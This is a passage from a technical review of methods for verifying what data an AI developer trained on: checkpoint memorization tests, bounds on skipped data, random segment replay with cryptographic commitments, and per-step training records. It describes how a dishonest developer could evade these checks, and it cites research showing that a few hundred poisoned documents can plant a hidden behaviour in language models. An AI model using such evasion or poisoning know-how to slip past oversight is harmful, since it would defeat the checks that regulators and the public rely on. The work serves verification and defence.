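Most individual examples had an above-median jump in their own segment, and unusually few had a jump in the lowest tenth. The averages therefore didn't come from just a handful of strongly memorized texts, which a small sample might miss. Even at the first checkpoint, when the model had barely begun to learn, the right segment had slightly more examples above the median than any other.

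The test therefore works on a sample of the data. A GPT-2 segment contains about 480,000 sequences. A 1% sample (4,800) was enough to show the diagonal, and sometimes 0.1% was enough. The diagonal was clearer in the larger Pythia models than in the smallest one.

Computing the loss on a text takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so running the tests on 1% samples takes about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. The verifier can therefore test every segment and replay only the ones that look wrong.

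### Testing the declared order

Under the seed rule, a developer that declares a false dataset also has to declare an order unrelated to the real one. The verifier can test for this one segment at a time:

1. Take a random sample from the whole declared dataset, compute each example's jump at checkpoint i, and find the median.
2. Take n examples from the data declared for segment i and count how many have a jump above that median. Call the count t.
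3. Compute the probability that n tosses of a fair coin would give at least t heads, which is the sum of C(n, k) / 2ⁿ for k from t to n.

The coin represents the case where the declared order is unrelated to the real one. The examples declared for segment i would then be a random sample of the training data, so each would have an even chance of beating the median. The baseline in step 1 comes from training data, not held-out data, because the test checks whether the model trained on these examples at some other time.

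Suppose 65 of 100 sampled examples beat the median. A fair coin gives 65 or more heads in 100 tosses with a probability of about 0.002. Such a small probability counts in the developer's favour, because it means the declared order is very probably related to the real one.

If only 55 of 100 examples beat the median, the result is inconclusive, because a fair coin would land heads at least 55 times in 100 flips 18% of the time. The verifier can take a larger sample or combine the counts from many checkpoints. With 550 out of 1,000, the probability drops to about 0.09%. Choi and colleagues suggest combining checkpoints to confirm the order of the whole run, since each checkpoint then needs relatively few examples. If a segment keeps failing with larger samples, they suggest replaying it or rejecting the transcript.

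Passing the order test doesn't show that the developer used all the data declared for a segment. Suppose 80% of the examples used in a segment fall above the median, but only half of the declared examples belong there and the model trained on the rest at other times. The expected share above the median is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%, the same result that looked convincing earlier. The verifier needs a different calculation to find out how much of a segment is missing.

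### Estimating how much data the developer skipped

If the developer declared an example but never trained on it, its jump should be similar to that of a held-out example. Choi and colleagues use this to put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer left out of training.

The verifier first finds a low threshold, such as the value that 10% of held-out jumps fall below. Few of the examples that the model really trained on should be that low. Write f_trained for the share of them that are, f_held for the share of held-out examples below the threshold (10% here), and κ for the fraction of the segment that the developer skipped. If the developer skipped examples at random, the share of the declared examples below the threshold will be:

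f_declared = (1 − κ) × f_trained + κ × f_held

The verifier can measure f_declared and f_held, but not f_trained, because that would require knowing which examples the developer really used. But f_trained cannot be negative, so f_declared must be at least κ × f_held. Dividing by f_held gives the bound, which the paper calls λ:

κ ≤ λ = f_declared / f_held

Suppose that 2% of trained examples and 10% of held-out examples fall below the threshold. If the developer used the whole segment, λ = 0.02 / 0.10 = 20%, so the verifier learns only that the developer skipped no more than about a fifth of the segment, even though it skipped nothing. If the developer skipped half the segment, f_declared is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.06, and λ rises to 60%.

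A high λ is therefore a reason to replay the segment, but it doesn't prove that data are missing. With the same figures, skipping 5% of the data would raise λ only from 20% to 24%. That would be hard to detect in a sample of 4,800 examples, where λ varies by about two percentage points by chance. The test becomes more sensitive when fewer trained examples fall below the threshold.

In the GPT-2 experiments, this share was evidently very small. Choi and colleagues simulated runs that skipped 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment and computed λ from 1% of the data, with 20 random seeds. When nothing was skipped, the bound was close to the true value of zero, and it consistently distinguished these segments from those with even small omissions. When the run skipped half the data, the distribution of jumps had two distinct peaks, one for the examples the model had trained on and one for the rest.

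The bound was also tight for Pythia with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not with 70 million. The researchers also tested longer segments on the largest model. Saving checkpoints less often weakens the test, probably because more of the data is old by the time of the next checkpoint. But λ for an honest segment was still only about 5% with 5,000 updates between checkpoints, which for Pythia is roughly 10 billion tokens, more than the entire GPT-2 run.

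λ is an estimate and can be slightly too low. The version of the paper that Choi and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference explains why. The share of skipped examples below the threshold may not exactly equal the share of held-out examples. Normally the trained examples below the threshold leave some slack, but if there are almost none, λ can come out below the true omission rate. This happened in some of the GPT-2 results. The authors recommend repeating the calculation with several thresholds to check that the answer doesn't depend on the choice.

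The assumption that the developer skipped examples at random is harder to accept. Suppose a regulator requires certain safety dialogues, which make up 1% of every segment. A developer could leave them all out and λ for the segment would hardly change. The verifier could apply the test to the dialogues alone, using held-out dialogues as the baseline. A segment of 480,000 sequences would contain 4,800 of the required dialogues, as many as in the samples that Choi and colleagues used.

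### Checkpoints from another run, or from no run

The order test and the omission bound apply to one segment at a time. The full heatmap also shows how long the memory of each segment lasts, which helps detect a transcript that presents two training runs as one. In the joined GPT-2 transcript described earlier, the scores for the first nine segments should fade gradually, but they drop abruptly to the held-out level at the switch between runs.

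This kind of test works only if traces of old data last, and there is now good evidence that they do. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) tested a finished OLMo model for traces of the order in which it saw the data on its first pass. The model had trained on another 544 billion tokens since then. The test still found the traces, with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰ of such a result arising by chance, but it needed 64 million tokens of text.

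A transcript may also contain checkpoints that no training run produced. Choi and colleagues simulated this for GPT-2 from the fifth checkpoint onward, and for Pythia with 1 billion weights between the 67th and 80th checkpoints. The loss on held-out data looked normal, so a verifier who checked only that would have accepted the transcripts. But the heatmaps, drawn from 1% of the data, had no diagonal for the fake checkpoints.

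### Where the signal is weak

Memorization becomes harder to detect toward the end of training, when the learning rate is low and each update changes the weights less. In the last 18 checkpoints of the Pythia model with 70 million weights, the jumps of trained and held-out examples overlapped almost completely, but the difference was still clear in the model with 1 billion weights.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, help to explain this. They took finished models with between 111 million and 3.9 billion weights and measured their loss on each training batch, in the order of training. With AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, the final weights are a weighted average of the contributions of all the updates. The contribution from update t gets the weight:

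cₜ = aₜ × (1 − aₜ₊₁) × (1 − aₜ₊₂) × … × (1 − a_T)

Here T is the last update, and aₜ is the learning rate at update t multiplied by the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. When the learning rate is close to zero, so is cₜ, and the batch leaves almost no trace. In runs where the learning rate fell to zero, the loss on the last batches rose back toward the level for unseen text, although the model had just trained on them.

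This is a problem for a verifier because developers often save special data, such as mathematics, code or instructions, for the end of training. Bergsma and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, for which Meta added mathematics problems during the final phase. The largest version, with 405 billion weights, did not benefit. Its learning rate was already tiny and fell to zero over the last 40 million tokens, or about three updates. A memory test would probably find no sign of those problems, even though a declaration that included them would be true.

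The weakness is predictable from the learning-rate schedule, the weight decay and the amount of data, which Bergsma and colleagues used to predict the shape of the curve with a correlation of about 0.98. Their curves describe the final weights, not the checkpoint after each segment, but a verifier could probably use the same reasoning to decide which segments need replay. The verifier should decide this before running the tests, because an honest developer's last segments may fail them too.

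Choi and colleagues found clearer memorization in larger Pythia models, but this trend may have more to do with the ratio of training tokens to weights than with model size. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the smallest had more than 4,000 tokens for each weight and the one with 1 billion weights had about 300. Bergsma and colleagues found that memorization shrinks as this ratio grows, and that models of different sizes show similar amounts when the ratio is the same. If the ratio explains the Pythia trend, a large model won't necessarily give a strong signal, especially if its developer trained it on a lot of data.

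Model design also affects memorization. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the subnetworks, called experts, so each expert trains on less data. Bergsma and colleagues found stronger memorization as they increased the number of experts from 1 to 32, though only in versions of their smallest model.

Choi and colleagues ran all their experiments on language models trained mainly on English text. They say the tests may need changes for models trained with many passes through a small dataset, as image models often are. After many passes, a model may have memorized every example so well that one more pass makes little difference.

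They also don't show what happens under *differential privacy*, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the weights and adds random noise. This is meant to suppress the effect that the tests measure. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents the largest open model its developers knew of that was trained with this protection from the start, and tests found no memorized text in it. Those tests checked whether the finished model would reproduce passages, which requires much stronger memorization than a small drop in loss does. A checkpoint test that averages over thousands of examples might still detect an effect, but there seem to be no published measurements.

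### Evidence from larger models

A 2025 report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, lists memory tests on checkpoints alongside replay as ways to verify a training transcript. But no published work appears to have repeated the omission experiment on a model with more than 1 billion weights. The nearest thing to a direct test is in *OVIG*, which applied a version of the memorization score to the fine-tuning of a model with 4 billion weights, as a baseline for its own method. The score failed to detect small, targeted changes to the updates.

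Kuditipudi and colleagues found support for the underlying effect at larger scales, in Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. They correlated the probability that a finished model gives each training example with the example's position in the training order. The correlations were only 0.001 to 0.1, but with up to a million short sequences they were far too consistent to be chance. To allow for some texts being easier than others, they subtracted the scores of an unrelated model, which cut the amount of text needed by about a factor of ten. Choi and colleagues' jump uses the previous checkpoint for the same purpose.

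They also found what looks like a wrong declaration for a real model. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the Pile, a large public text collection, from which EleutherAI had removed duplicates. But the model's memory matched the order of the version that still contained the duplicates, and the probability of such a match by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers commonly use this model to study how training works, and it had been public for more than two years. An order test can therefore expose a false statement about a whole dataset, at least when the verifier has both candidate orders to compare.

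Kuditipudi and colleagues also suggest that a developer could protect confidential data by revealing the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles, and letting outsiders run the test on that part. This would confirm the order of the articles but would not verify anything about the undisclosed data.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related check, used for a different purpose on a much larger model. Volunteers trained the model, which has 72 billion weights, over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join and earn payment. To stop participants from copying each other's work, the system assigned each of them particular data. A validator applied some of the proposed updates to the model and compared how much the loss fell on the participant's assigned data and on random data. If the loss fell more on the random data, the participant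 got a negative score.

The method comes from an earlier run with 1.2 billion weights. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), the score μ is a running average:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(g_assigned − g_random)

Each g is the fall in loss on one of the two samples, and γ sets how slowly the average changes. Over time, μ should be positive for participants who use their assigned data and near zero for those who ignore it. Averaging is necessary because any single comparison is noisy.

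In the 72-billion-weight run, the validator examined each participant's update separately, after only 30 local training steps. A verifier with ordinary checkpoints has a harder task, because a thousand or more updates may separate one checkpoint from the next. The system's use at this scale makes it more plausible that checkpoint tests would work on large models, but does not show how well.

### Data the verifier does not have

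All of these tests check for memory of the declared data, so they cannot detect the addition of undeclared data. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, the test showed no difference even when the run used 50% more data in a segment than the transcript declared. *Training Witnesses* makes the same objection to such methods.

The tests can help when undeclared data replaced declared data, because the missing examples raise the omission bound. When the developer only added data, the verifier has to compare how the weights changed with how the declared data would have changed them.

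## Replaying segments to find data that was mixed in

Memory tests can't find undeclared data, but every extra example contributes to a gradient and so changes the next checkpoint. A verifier who replays the segment with only the declared data will get weights that differ from that checkpoint, and can see the difference without knowing what the extra data were.

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a public trust that would license training data to commercial developers who promised to train on nothing else. To check the promise, the trust would test whether the starting weights looked random and then replay parts of the run. They pointed out that no method of choosing which parts to replay came with a formal guarantee, and that developers might not want to hand over their weights.

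### Measuring the difference

To replay segment i, the verifier loads the reported checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, along with any running averages that the optimizer keeps between updates, and trains as declared to reach its own end point, Ŵᵢ. It then measures how far Ŵᵢ is from the reported checkpoint Wᵢ, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, and compares the answer with a tolerance, ε. Choi and colleagues use this formula for the relative distance, or *reproduction error*:

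eᵢ = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ ½ × ( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ) ]

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, calculated over all the weights at once. The denominator is the average of the distance the weights moved in the replay and the distance they moved according to the transcript. The error is 0 if the two end points coincide, and it can't exceed 2 because the end points can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the common start.

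Suppose the weights moved 10 units in the transcript and 9.8 in the replay, and the two end points are 0.2 apart. The error is that gap divided by the average movement, 0.2 / 9.9, or about 2%. If the weights moved 12 units in the transcript and 10 in the replay, and the end points are 5 apart, the error is 5 / 11, or about 45%. The gap is divided by the movement because the learning rate falls during training, so the weights tend to move less in later segments. A gap of 0.2 is only 2% of a 10-unit movement, but 40% of a 0.5-unit movement.

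Because of hardware noise, even an honest segment has an error above zero. Choi and colleagues call a segment reproducible if, over the noise, its error stays below ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ. The verifier can choose ε by repeating the same segment several times with the same data and measuring how far apart the results are. Setting ε just above that spread catches smaller amounts of undeclared data than a looser tolerance would, but is more likely to reject an honest developer.

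If a segment fails, the verifier can replay it a few more times. If the replays end close together and the reported checkpoint is well outside the group, noise is not a plausible explanation. The verifier still can't tell from the failure what was wrong with the declaration, because omitted data, a different data order or a misstated learning rate would also move the end point.

The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce the segment, but some developers use chips that an outsider can't easily buy. In that case, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat the chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. The verifier then applies all its checks to the shorter segments between those checkpoints, and can ask for further subdivision until they are short enough for it to replay one itself.

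### The addition experiment

Choi and colleagues tested whether replay can detect added data in their 18-segment GPT-2 run. In each trial they altered one segment (the first, tenth or last) and left the others as declared. To a segment of 490 million tokens, they added either 50% more data from the same source (roughly 245 million tokens of web text) or 5% more from a different source (roughly 25 million tokens of GitHub code). They ran each version with four random seeds and included unaltered runs for comparison.

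The memory test, run on 1% of the declared data, showed nothing unusual, but the size of the weight change between consecutive checkpoints, ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖, spiked at the altered segments. Replay then confirmed the problem, because the reported checkpoints were further from the replayed ones than honest repeats were from each other.

These results don't show how much the source of the data matters. The larger addition was web text and the smaller one was code, so the amount and the kind of data changed together. Code may shift the weights in a more distinctive direction than more of the same web text would, in which case 5% extra web text would be harder to detect.

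A second experiment tested a smaller addition from the same source. For the Pythia model with 70 million weights, the researchers added 1/32 more data (about 3%) to the first, 72nd or 143rd segment, with five seeds. Replay again distinguished the altered segments from honest ones. The weight changes were less informative, and the paper reports a suspicious spike only for the segment in the middle of training.

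The verifier can measure weight changes without any training, by subtracting one checkpoint from another. But this test compares each segment with its neighbours, so if the developer added data to every segment, the whole curve would rise and no segment would stand out. The total may also look normal if undeclared data replaced declared data, although the omission bound from the memory tests should then rise. Choi and colleagues therefore have the verifier replay some randomly chosen segments even when nothing looks suspicious.

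Together, the two methods can detect added data if it affects a large share of the segments or is big enough to cause a spike. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

### How many segments to replay

Suppose that a share f of the segments contain undeclared data. A segment that the verifier picks at random is honest with probability 1 − f, and r independent picks are all honest with probability (1 − f)ʳ. The chance of replaying at least one altered segment is therefore:

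P = 1 − (1 − f)ʳ

To have a 95% chance of replaying at least one altered segment, the verifier needs (1 − f)ʳ to be at most 0.05, so r must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), or about 3 / f when f is small. If 10% of the segments are altered, 29 replays are enough, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. If 1% are altered, the verifier needs 299 replays.

The number of replays needed depends on the share of altered segments, not on the length of the run. For a run with 1,000 segments, 29 replays take 2.9% of the original computation. The GPT-2 run has only 18 segments, so the verifier would have to repeat most of it. Saving checkpoints more often divides a run into more segments, so the verifier can repeat a smaller share of the computation, but the developer has to store more checkpoints.

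The odds are much worse when the undeclared data are all in one place. If one segment in 1,000 is altered, 29 replays have only about a 3% chance of including it. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to replay 950 of the 1,000 segments, which is nearly the whole run. Shorter segments don't help, because the chance of replaying any particular batch is the fraction of the run that the verifier repeats.

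Peigné and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a developer that trains on more data than it declared. In their design, the verifier checks individual updates instead of segments. If the run used α times the declared amount of data, a share 1 − 1/α of the updates used undeclared data, and Q random checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − α^(−Q). For a 99% chance of finding one, two checks are enough if the real dataset was ten times the declared size, seven if it was twice the declared size, and 49 if it was only 10% larger.

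Replaying segments might require even fewer checks. If the extra data were spread evenly through the run, every segment would contain some of it, and replaying a single segment could reveal it. But each segment would also contain a lot of training on declared data, so the extra data's effect would have to be large enough to distinguish from noise.

The formula for P holds only if an altered segment always fails when the verifier replays it. If it fails with probability p, the chance of missing every altered segment rises to (1 − fp)ʳ. With f = 10% and p = 50%, 29 replays catch at least one altered segment about 77% of the time instead of 95%. Replaying more segments also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each honest segment has a 0.5% chance of failing, an audit of 29 honest segments will wrongly flag at least one about 14% of the time. The verifier should therefore replay a failed segment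 again before accusing anyone.

### Drawing the segments after the commitment

All these odds depend on the developer not knowing which segments the verifier will replay. If it knew, it could record those segments truthfully and falsify the rest of the transcript. The developer must therefore commit to every checkpoint before the verifier draws the segments, so that it can't change the record afterward.

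In *OVIG*, the owner of a model hires a trainer to fine-tune it. The trainer publishes Merkle roots for the final model and for all the saved checkpoints. The protocol then hashes those roots together with a public random value generated after the trainer published them, and the hash determines which intervals the verifiers replay.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) designed a similar procedure for scientists who want to verify each other's models. The scientist training the model posts a full plan for the run to a shared ledger, then commits to the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data), using one Merkle root per epoch. Random values that appear after each commitment determine which segments will be checked. The scientist keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their measurements.

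Nguyen and colleagues point out a weakness in drawing segments while the run is still going. If the total number of draws is fixed and the scientist can see each one, the scientist will know after the last draw that the rest of the run won't be checked. They suggest selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the scientist can't use the draws from one epoch to predict those in the next. They didn't test this in their experiments, because they drew all the segments at the start and did not build the ledger.

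The checkpoints must also belong to one continuous run. *OVIG* enforces this by committing to a single sequence of checkpoints, so each interval starts at the checkpoint where the previous one ended. The first checkpoint must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the model the trainer returns. Nguyen and colleagues leave this check to a future version and say comparing the committed hashes would be enough.

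A low chance of detection may still deter cheating if the penalty is high enough. Under *OVIG*, the trainer puts down a deposit and loses some of it if any replayed interval fails. For one example job, the required deposit was about $490 when the verifiers replayed 5% of the intervals and about $2,440 when they replayed 1%. The required deposit also depends on how much the trainer would gain from an undetected deviation. That gain may be modest for a hired contractor, but perhaps no deposit would deter a government hiding a military capability.

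### Tolerances in OVIG and SciCheck

*OVIG* compares gradients rather than weights. After replaying an interval, the verifier computes the gradient of the same batch at its own final weights and at the reported ones, then takes the difference between the two gradients for each weight. The paper gives two reasons for this choice. Some training settings shrink or cap the updates, which can make a deviation look smaller in the weights than in the gradients. A single overall distance can also hide a large difference that affects only a few weights.

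To set the tolerance, someone first runs a short stretch of honest training and replays it on several types of chip. The experiments used ten, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. For each weight j, the calibration records the largest difference that any honest replay produced, Δⱼ. The limit at each percentile p is then:

B(p) = 3 × (the p-th percentile of all the Δⱼ)

The verifier compares the differences from the interval it is checking with these limits at many percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. It does the same for differences relative to the size of the gradient. The interval passes only if its differences stay within every limit. The factor of 3 is a safety margin for honest trainers.

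Even without that margin, the limits rejected at most 0.433% of honest updates in tests on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. *OVIG* also tested limits from one configuration on another, with the margin included. These rejected 0.055% of honest intervals on average and 1.1% in the worst case, when limits calibrated on a mathematics dataset were applied to general instructions.

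The detection tests altered 200 of 1,000 intervals in several ways, including leaving out a tenth of each batch and changing a small part of the input. The limits caught all 200. When an interval was a single update, changing one token of text produced gradient differences roughly 700 to 1,000 times the limit. This suggests that a verifier can detect very small changes to the data if it checks the right update.

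*OVIG* also measured how much deviation different tolerances allow. For each method, the researchers found the largest change to the updates that would still pass and tested whether it was enough to alter a chosen prediction. For the language model Qwen3-4B, a limit on the distance between weights never allowed such a change over intervals of one update, but allowed it 31% of the time over 400 updates and every time over 2,000. The gradient limits never allowed it at any interval length tested.

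This concern applies to the reproduction error, because it is also a distance between weights and the GPT-2 segments were 1,000 updates long. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, because the weight limit had to allow for differences between ten types of chip. A verifier using the same chips as the developer could set a tighter limit. Still, a segment whose weight distance is within the limit could contain a small, targeted deviation.

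Longer intervals need much less storage, but their main drawback is looser checking. For a run of a million updates, going from one update per interval to 2,000 reduced storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. With a committee of five replaying 5% of the intervals, verification added 14.3% to the computation. These figures are for fine-tuning about 25 million of a model's 4 billion weights, with the rest fixed. In pre-training all the weights change, so the checkpoints would be far larger.

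Nguyen and colleagues have the verifier set the tolerance by training a reference model, replaying some segments of that run, and multiplying the largest error by 10. They tested this on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, replaying ten segments of 50 updates from each submitted run. The check rejected every run in which 10% or more of the training examples had been corrupted. Such corruption affects the whole run, so replaying any segment reveals it.

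They also tested the sampling formula directly, using records in which part of the declared training never happened. When 10% of the run was missing, the formula says ten replays should miss the problem at most 35% of the time, but the measured rate was 31–49%, depending on the network. With 30% missing, the formula gives 3%, and they measured 2–4%. With half missing, no false record passed.

The image classifier's calculations were not exactly repeatable on the GPU, and this noise forced the tolerance up. The tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's reference run. At 0.84, a checkpoint could be wrong by 84% of the distance the weights moved and still pass. In one case the verifier selected a segment in which only 35 of the 50 updates had taken place, but the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

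Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. That would be impractical for a large model, but the short calibration in *OVIG* suggests that a full reference run isn't necessary.

Neither system was tested on undeclared examples added to a run. Nguyen and colleagues expect replay to catch them but say they have not tried it. The direct evidence on data addition still comes from the experiments on GPT-2 (124 million weights) and Pythia (70 million weights).

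### Why small additions matter

Some kinds of data can affect a model even when the amount added is too small to detect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and included a fixed number of harmful documents in the training data. About 250 documents were enough to give every model a hidden unwanted behaviour, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the effect did not appear.

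Researchers had assumed that the number of harmful documents would have to grow with the dataset. If the number stays roughly constant, the harmful share shrinks as models get larger. For the model with 13 billion weights, the documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was 1/32 of one Pythia segment, or about 0.02% of the run, which is more than 100 times that share.

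The hidden behaviour in these main experiments was simple, and Souly and colleagues found in smaller tests that further training on clean data can weaken such effects. Some harmful capabilities may need more data, but the results still mean that a verifier can't treat a small reproduction error as proof that nothing important is missing from the declaration.

### What exact reproducibility would add

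The noise comes mostly from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. If the developer and verifier could remove this variation, the tolerance could be zero. A single undeclared document would then almost certainly change some of the weights, and replaying that segment would reveal it.

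One way to do this, described in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), is for the trainer and verifier to round intermediate results, which removes most small differences. Occasionally a value is so close to a rounding boundary that noise could change which way it rounds. The trainer records which way it rounded these values, and the verifier rounds them the same way during the replay. The records are large. According to *OVIG*, this method needs about 1,149 times as much storage and data transfer as comparing gradients, and adds 4.75 times as much computation.

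The alternative is to fix the order of the calculations during training. Peigné and colleagues measured the cost for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips:

| Length of each training sequence | Normal time per update | Time with exact reproducibility | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
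| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time goes into computing gradients for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, so the overhead grows with the length of the text. For a $100 million training run, the range corresponds to $1.6–8.2 million. The developer pays this for the whole run because it doesn't know which segments the verifier will choose.

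These measurements cover only one way of dividing the work between chips. Large runs often also split the arithmetic within each layer across several chips, which must then add up their results. Peigné and colleagues found that the available settings for adding these results in a fixed order reduce communication speed by 64–89%. They expect the effect on total training time to be small in typical setups, because chips can communicate while they calculate, but they have not measured it. Exact replay also depends on the type of chip, since different designs add and round in different ways.

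Hardware faults also limit replay. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, and Peigné and colleagues put the rate at about one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 of these errors. If each error changed the weights and the errors were spread randomly across 1,000 segments, about 10% to 63% of the segments would fail an exact comparison even if the developer was honest. The verifier would need a way to tell hardware faults from undeclared data, which Peigné and colleagues list as an open problem.

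Exact replay also doesn't change the chance that the sampled segments include one with mixed-in data. Improving on that chance without more replay requires evidence about every update, such as the step records proposed in *Training Witnesses*.

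## Recording each training step as it happens

Segment replay leaves most of a run unexamined. A *step record* is a tamper-evident entry, written during training, that ties one weight update to the data batch that produced it. With a record for every update, the verifier has some evidence about the whole run. Each record contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, so the second fingerprint in one record has to match the first fingerprint in the next.

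If the developer trains on an undeclared batch and records it, the batch's hash appears in the chain, and the verifier can see that the declaration does not cover it. If the developer leaves the update out, the weights change between two records, and the fingerprints on either side disagree. The developer could also record a different batch from the one used. All the fingerprints would then match, and the verifier could detect the false record only by repeating that update. The verifier therefore needs random sampling only to catch records with the wrong batch.

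Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma built such a system, which they describe in *Training Witnesses*. It adds a recording program to the developer's training code. The program runs on the developer's own machines and sends the chain of records to the verifier.

### What goes into a record

The chain starts with hashes of the initial weights, the initial optimizer state and the *update program*, the compiled code that turns a batch and the current weights into new weights. The system measures the size of this program because a very large one could contain training data that no batch hash would cover.

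Each update then adds fingerprints of three things. The batch is the simplest, since the recording program can hash its tokens directly.

Fully hashing billions of weights at every update would be too slow, so the recording program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, much narrower matrix Q and hashes the product, θQ. If a row of θ has d weights and Q has l columns, the row shrinks from d numbers to l. The columns of Q are random unit vectors at right angles to each other.

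A change δ to a row of weights leaves the fingerprint unchanged only if δQ = 0, meaning the effects of the altered weights cancel exactly. Q is random and has l columns, so any l of its rows are almost certainly linearly independent, and changes to l or fewer weights in a row cannot cancel. A hidden change must therefore alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. For example, if each row has 2,000 weights and Q has 20 columns, the change must alter at least 21 weights in a row. The more weights a hidden change alters, the easier it is to find by comparing randomly chosen weights.

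The third fingerprint covers the optimizer's running averages, which carry traces of earlier batches into later updates. In each of T rounds, the recording program multiplies these averages by random numbers and adds up the results. Two different sets of averages have at most a 1/2 chance of giving the same sum in one round, so they have at most a 2⁻ᵀ chance of matching in all T rounds. With 20 rounds, that is about one in a million.

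Finally, the program adds the previous record's hash to the new record and signs the new record. It uses each signing key once and then replaces it. Editing an old record would change its hash and break the link to the next record, and the key needed to sign a replacement no longer exists.

### Repeating about one update in a hundred

After recording the result of an update, the program decides whether to repeat the update. It hashes the new fingerprints together with the previous record and a random value specific to the run, then converts the hash to a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, it repeats the update. The developer can't know the decision in advance because it depends on the update's result, which is recorded first. The verifier also allows only one attempt for each run-specific value and counts an abandoned run as a failure, so the developer can't start over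 to get a more convenient selection.

The program starts the repeat from the old weights, which it recovers by subtracting the update from the new ones. It copies the optimizer state to ordinary memory beforehand. It then runs the update program on the recorded batch and compares the weight fingerprint and the whole optimizer state with the recorded result. It also writes one randomly chosen weight from each version into the chain. Because the repeat uses the same chips moments later, the system avoids the differences between hardware types that forced *OVIG* to loosen its limits.

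Copying the optimizer state at every update costs time, so the program can copy it less often and replay from the last copy when necessary. If r is the number of copies per update, p the chance of a repeat, γ the cost of a copy and ε the cost of replaying one update, the average cost per update is:

cost = γr + ½ × εp × (1/r − 1)

If copying and replaying cost the same and p is 1%, the cost is lowest with about one copy every 14 updates.

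The verifier reads the chain once, from beginning to end, and checks the signatures, the matching fingerprints and the results of the repeats. It does no training and needs only one processor core, and the memory required does not grow with the length of the chain. The verifier then computes the fingerprint and hash of the released model and looks for both in the chain, to tie the record to that model.

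### Was this text used?

To make the record searchable, the program also applies the rolling hash mentioned earlier to every stretch of L tokens in a batch:

H(x₁, …, x_L) = x₁a^(L−1) + x₂a^(L−2) + … + x_L (mod p)

Here each x is a token's number, a is a fixed base and p is now a large prime. Moving along by one token means removing the first term, multiplying by a and adding the next token's number.

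A novelist who wants to know whether a chapter was in the training data can hash the chapter in the same way and search the chain for the hashes. A match identifies the update whose record contains the passage. If none of the hashes appear and the chain passes every other check, the novelist can conclude that no recorded batch contains any stretch of L tokens from the chapter, which memory tests on checkpoints can't establish.

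The search misses paraphrases, and it also depends on each record identifying the right batch. If a record misstates its data and the random repeats don't catch it, the search will miss the text that was actually in that batch.

Liu and Sharma also run a public leaderboard that checks chains as they arrive and compares their hashes with known text collections, which can show what share of a run's data came from each collection. But searchable hashes, like bare document hashes, let anyone who already has a text find out whether it was used. Text that nobody else holds stays private, although the verifier can see that the run contained unidentified data.

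### Cost and detection in the experiments

The tests covered language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, split across two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory when 1% of updates were repeated. These figures come from 100 million tokens of training rather than a full pre-training run, and from far fewer GPUs than the 16,384 Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The results give some reason for optimism about larger clusters, because the relative overhead was lowest when the GPUs spent time communicating, during which the recording program could copy data.

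To test detection, the researchers added, omitted or substituted training sequences in varying amounts. The system caught all three kinds of alteration almost every time once the amount was large enough to matter for data poisoning. The 2023 memory tests by Choi and colleagues did worse overall and could not reliably detect additions. However, Choi and colleagues meant those tests to be combined with segment replay, which this comparison left out.

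The weight fingerprint detected random changes to the weights, as well as changes that the researchers, with full knowledge of Q, had designed to alter the model's output.

### When only a few updates are false

These detection rates depend on how many updates the alteration affects. If n records misstate their batches and the program repeats 1% of updates at random, the chance of repeating at least one false one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

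| Updates with false records | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 25 | 22% |
| 100 | 63% |
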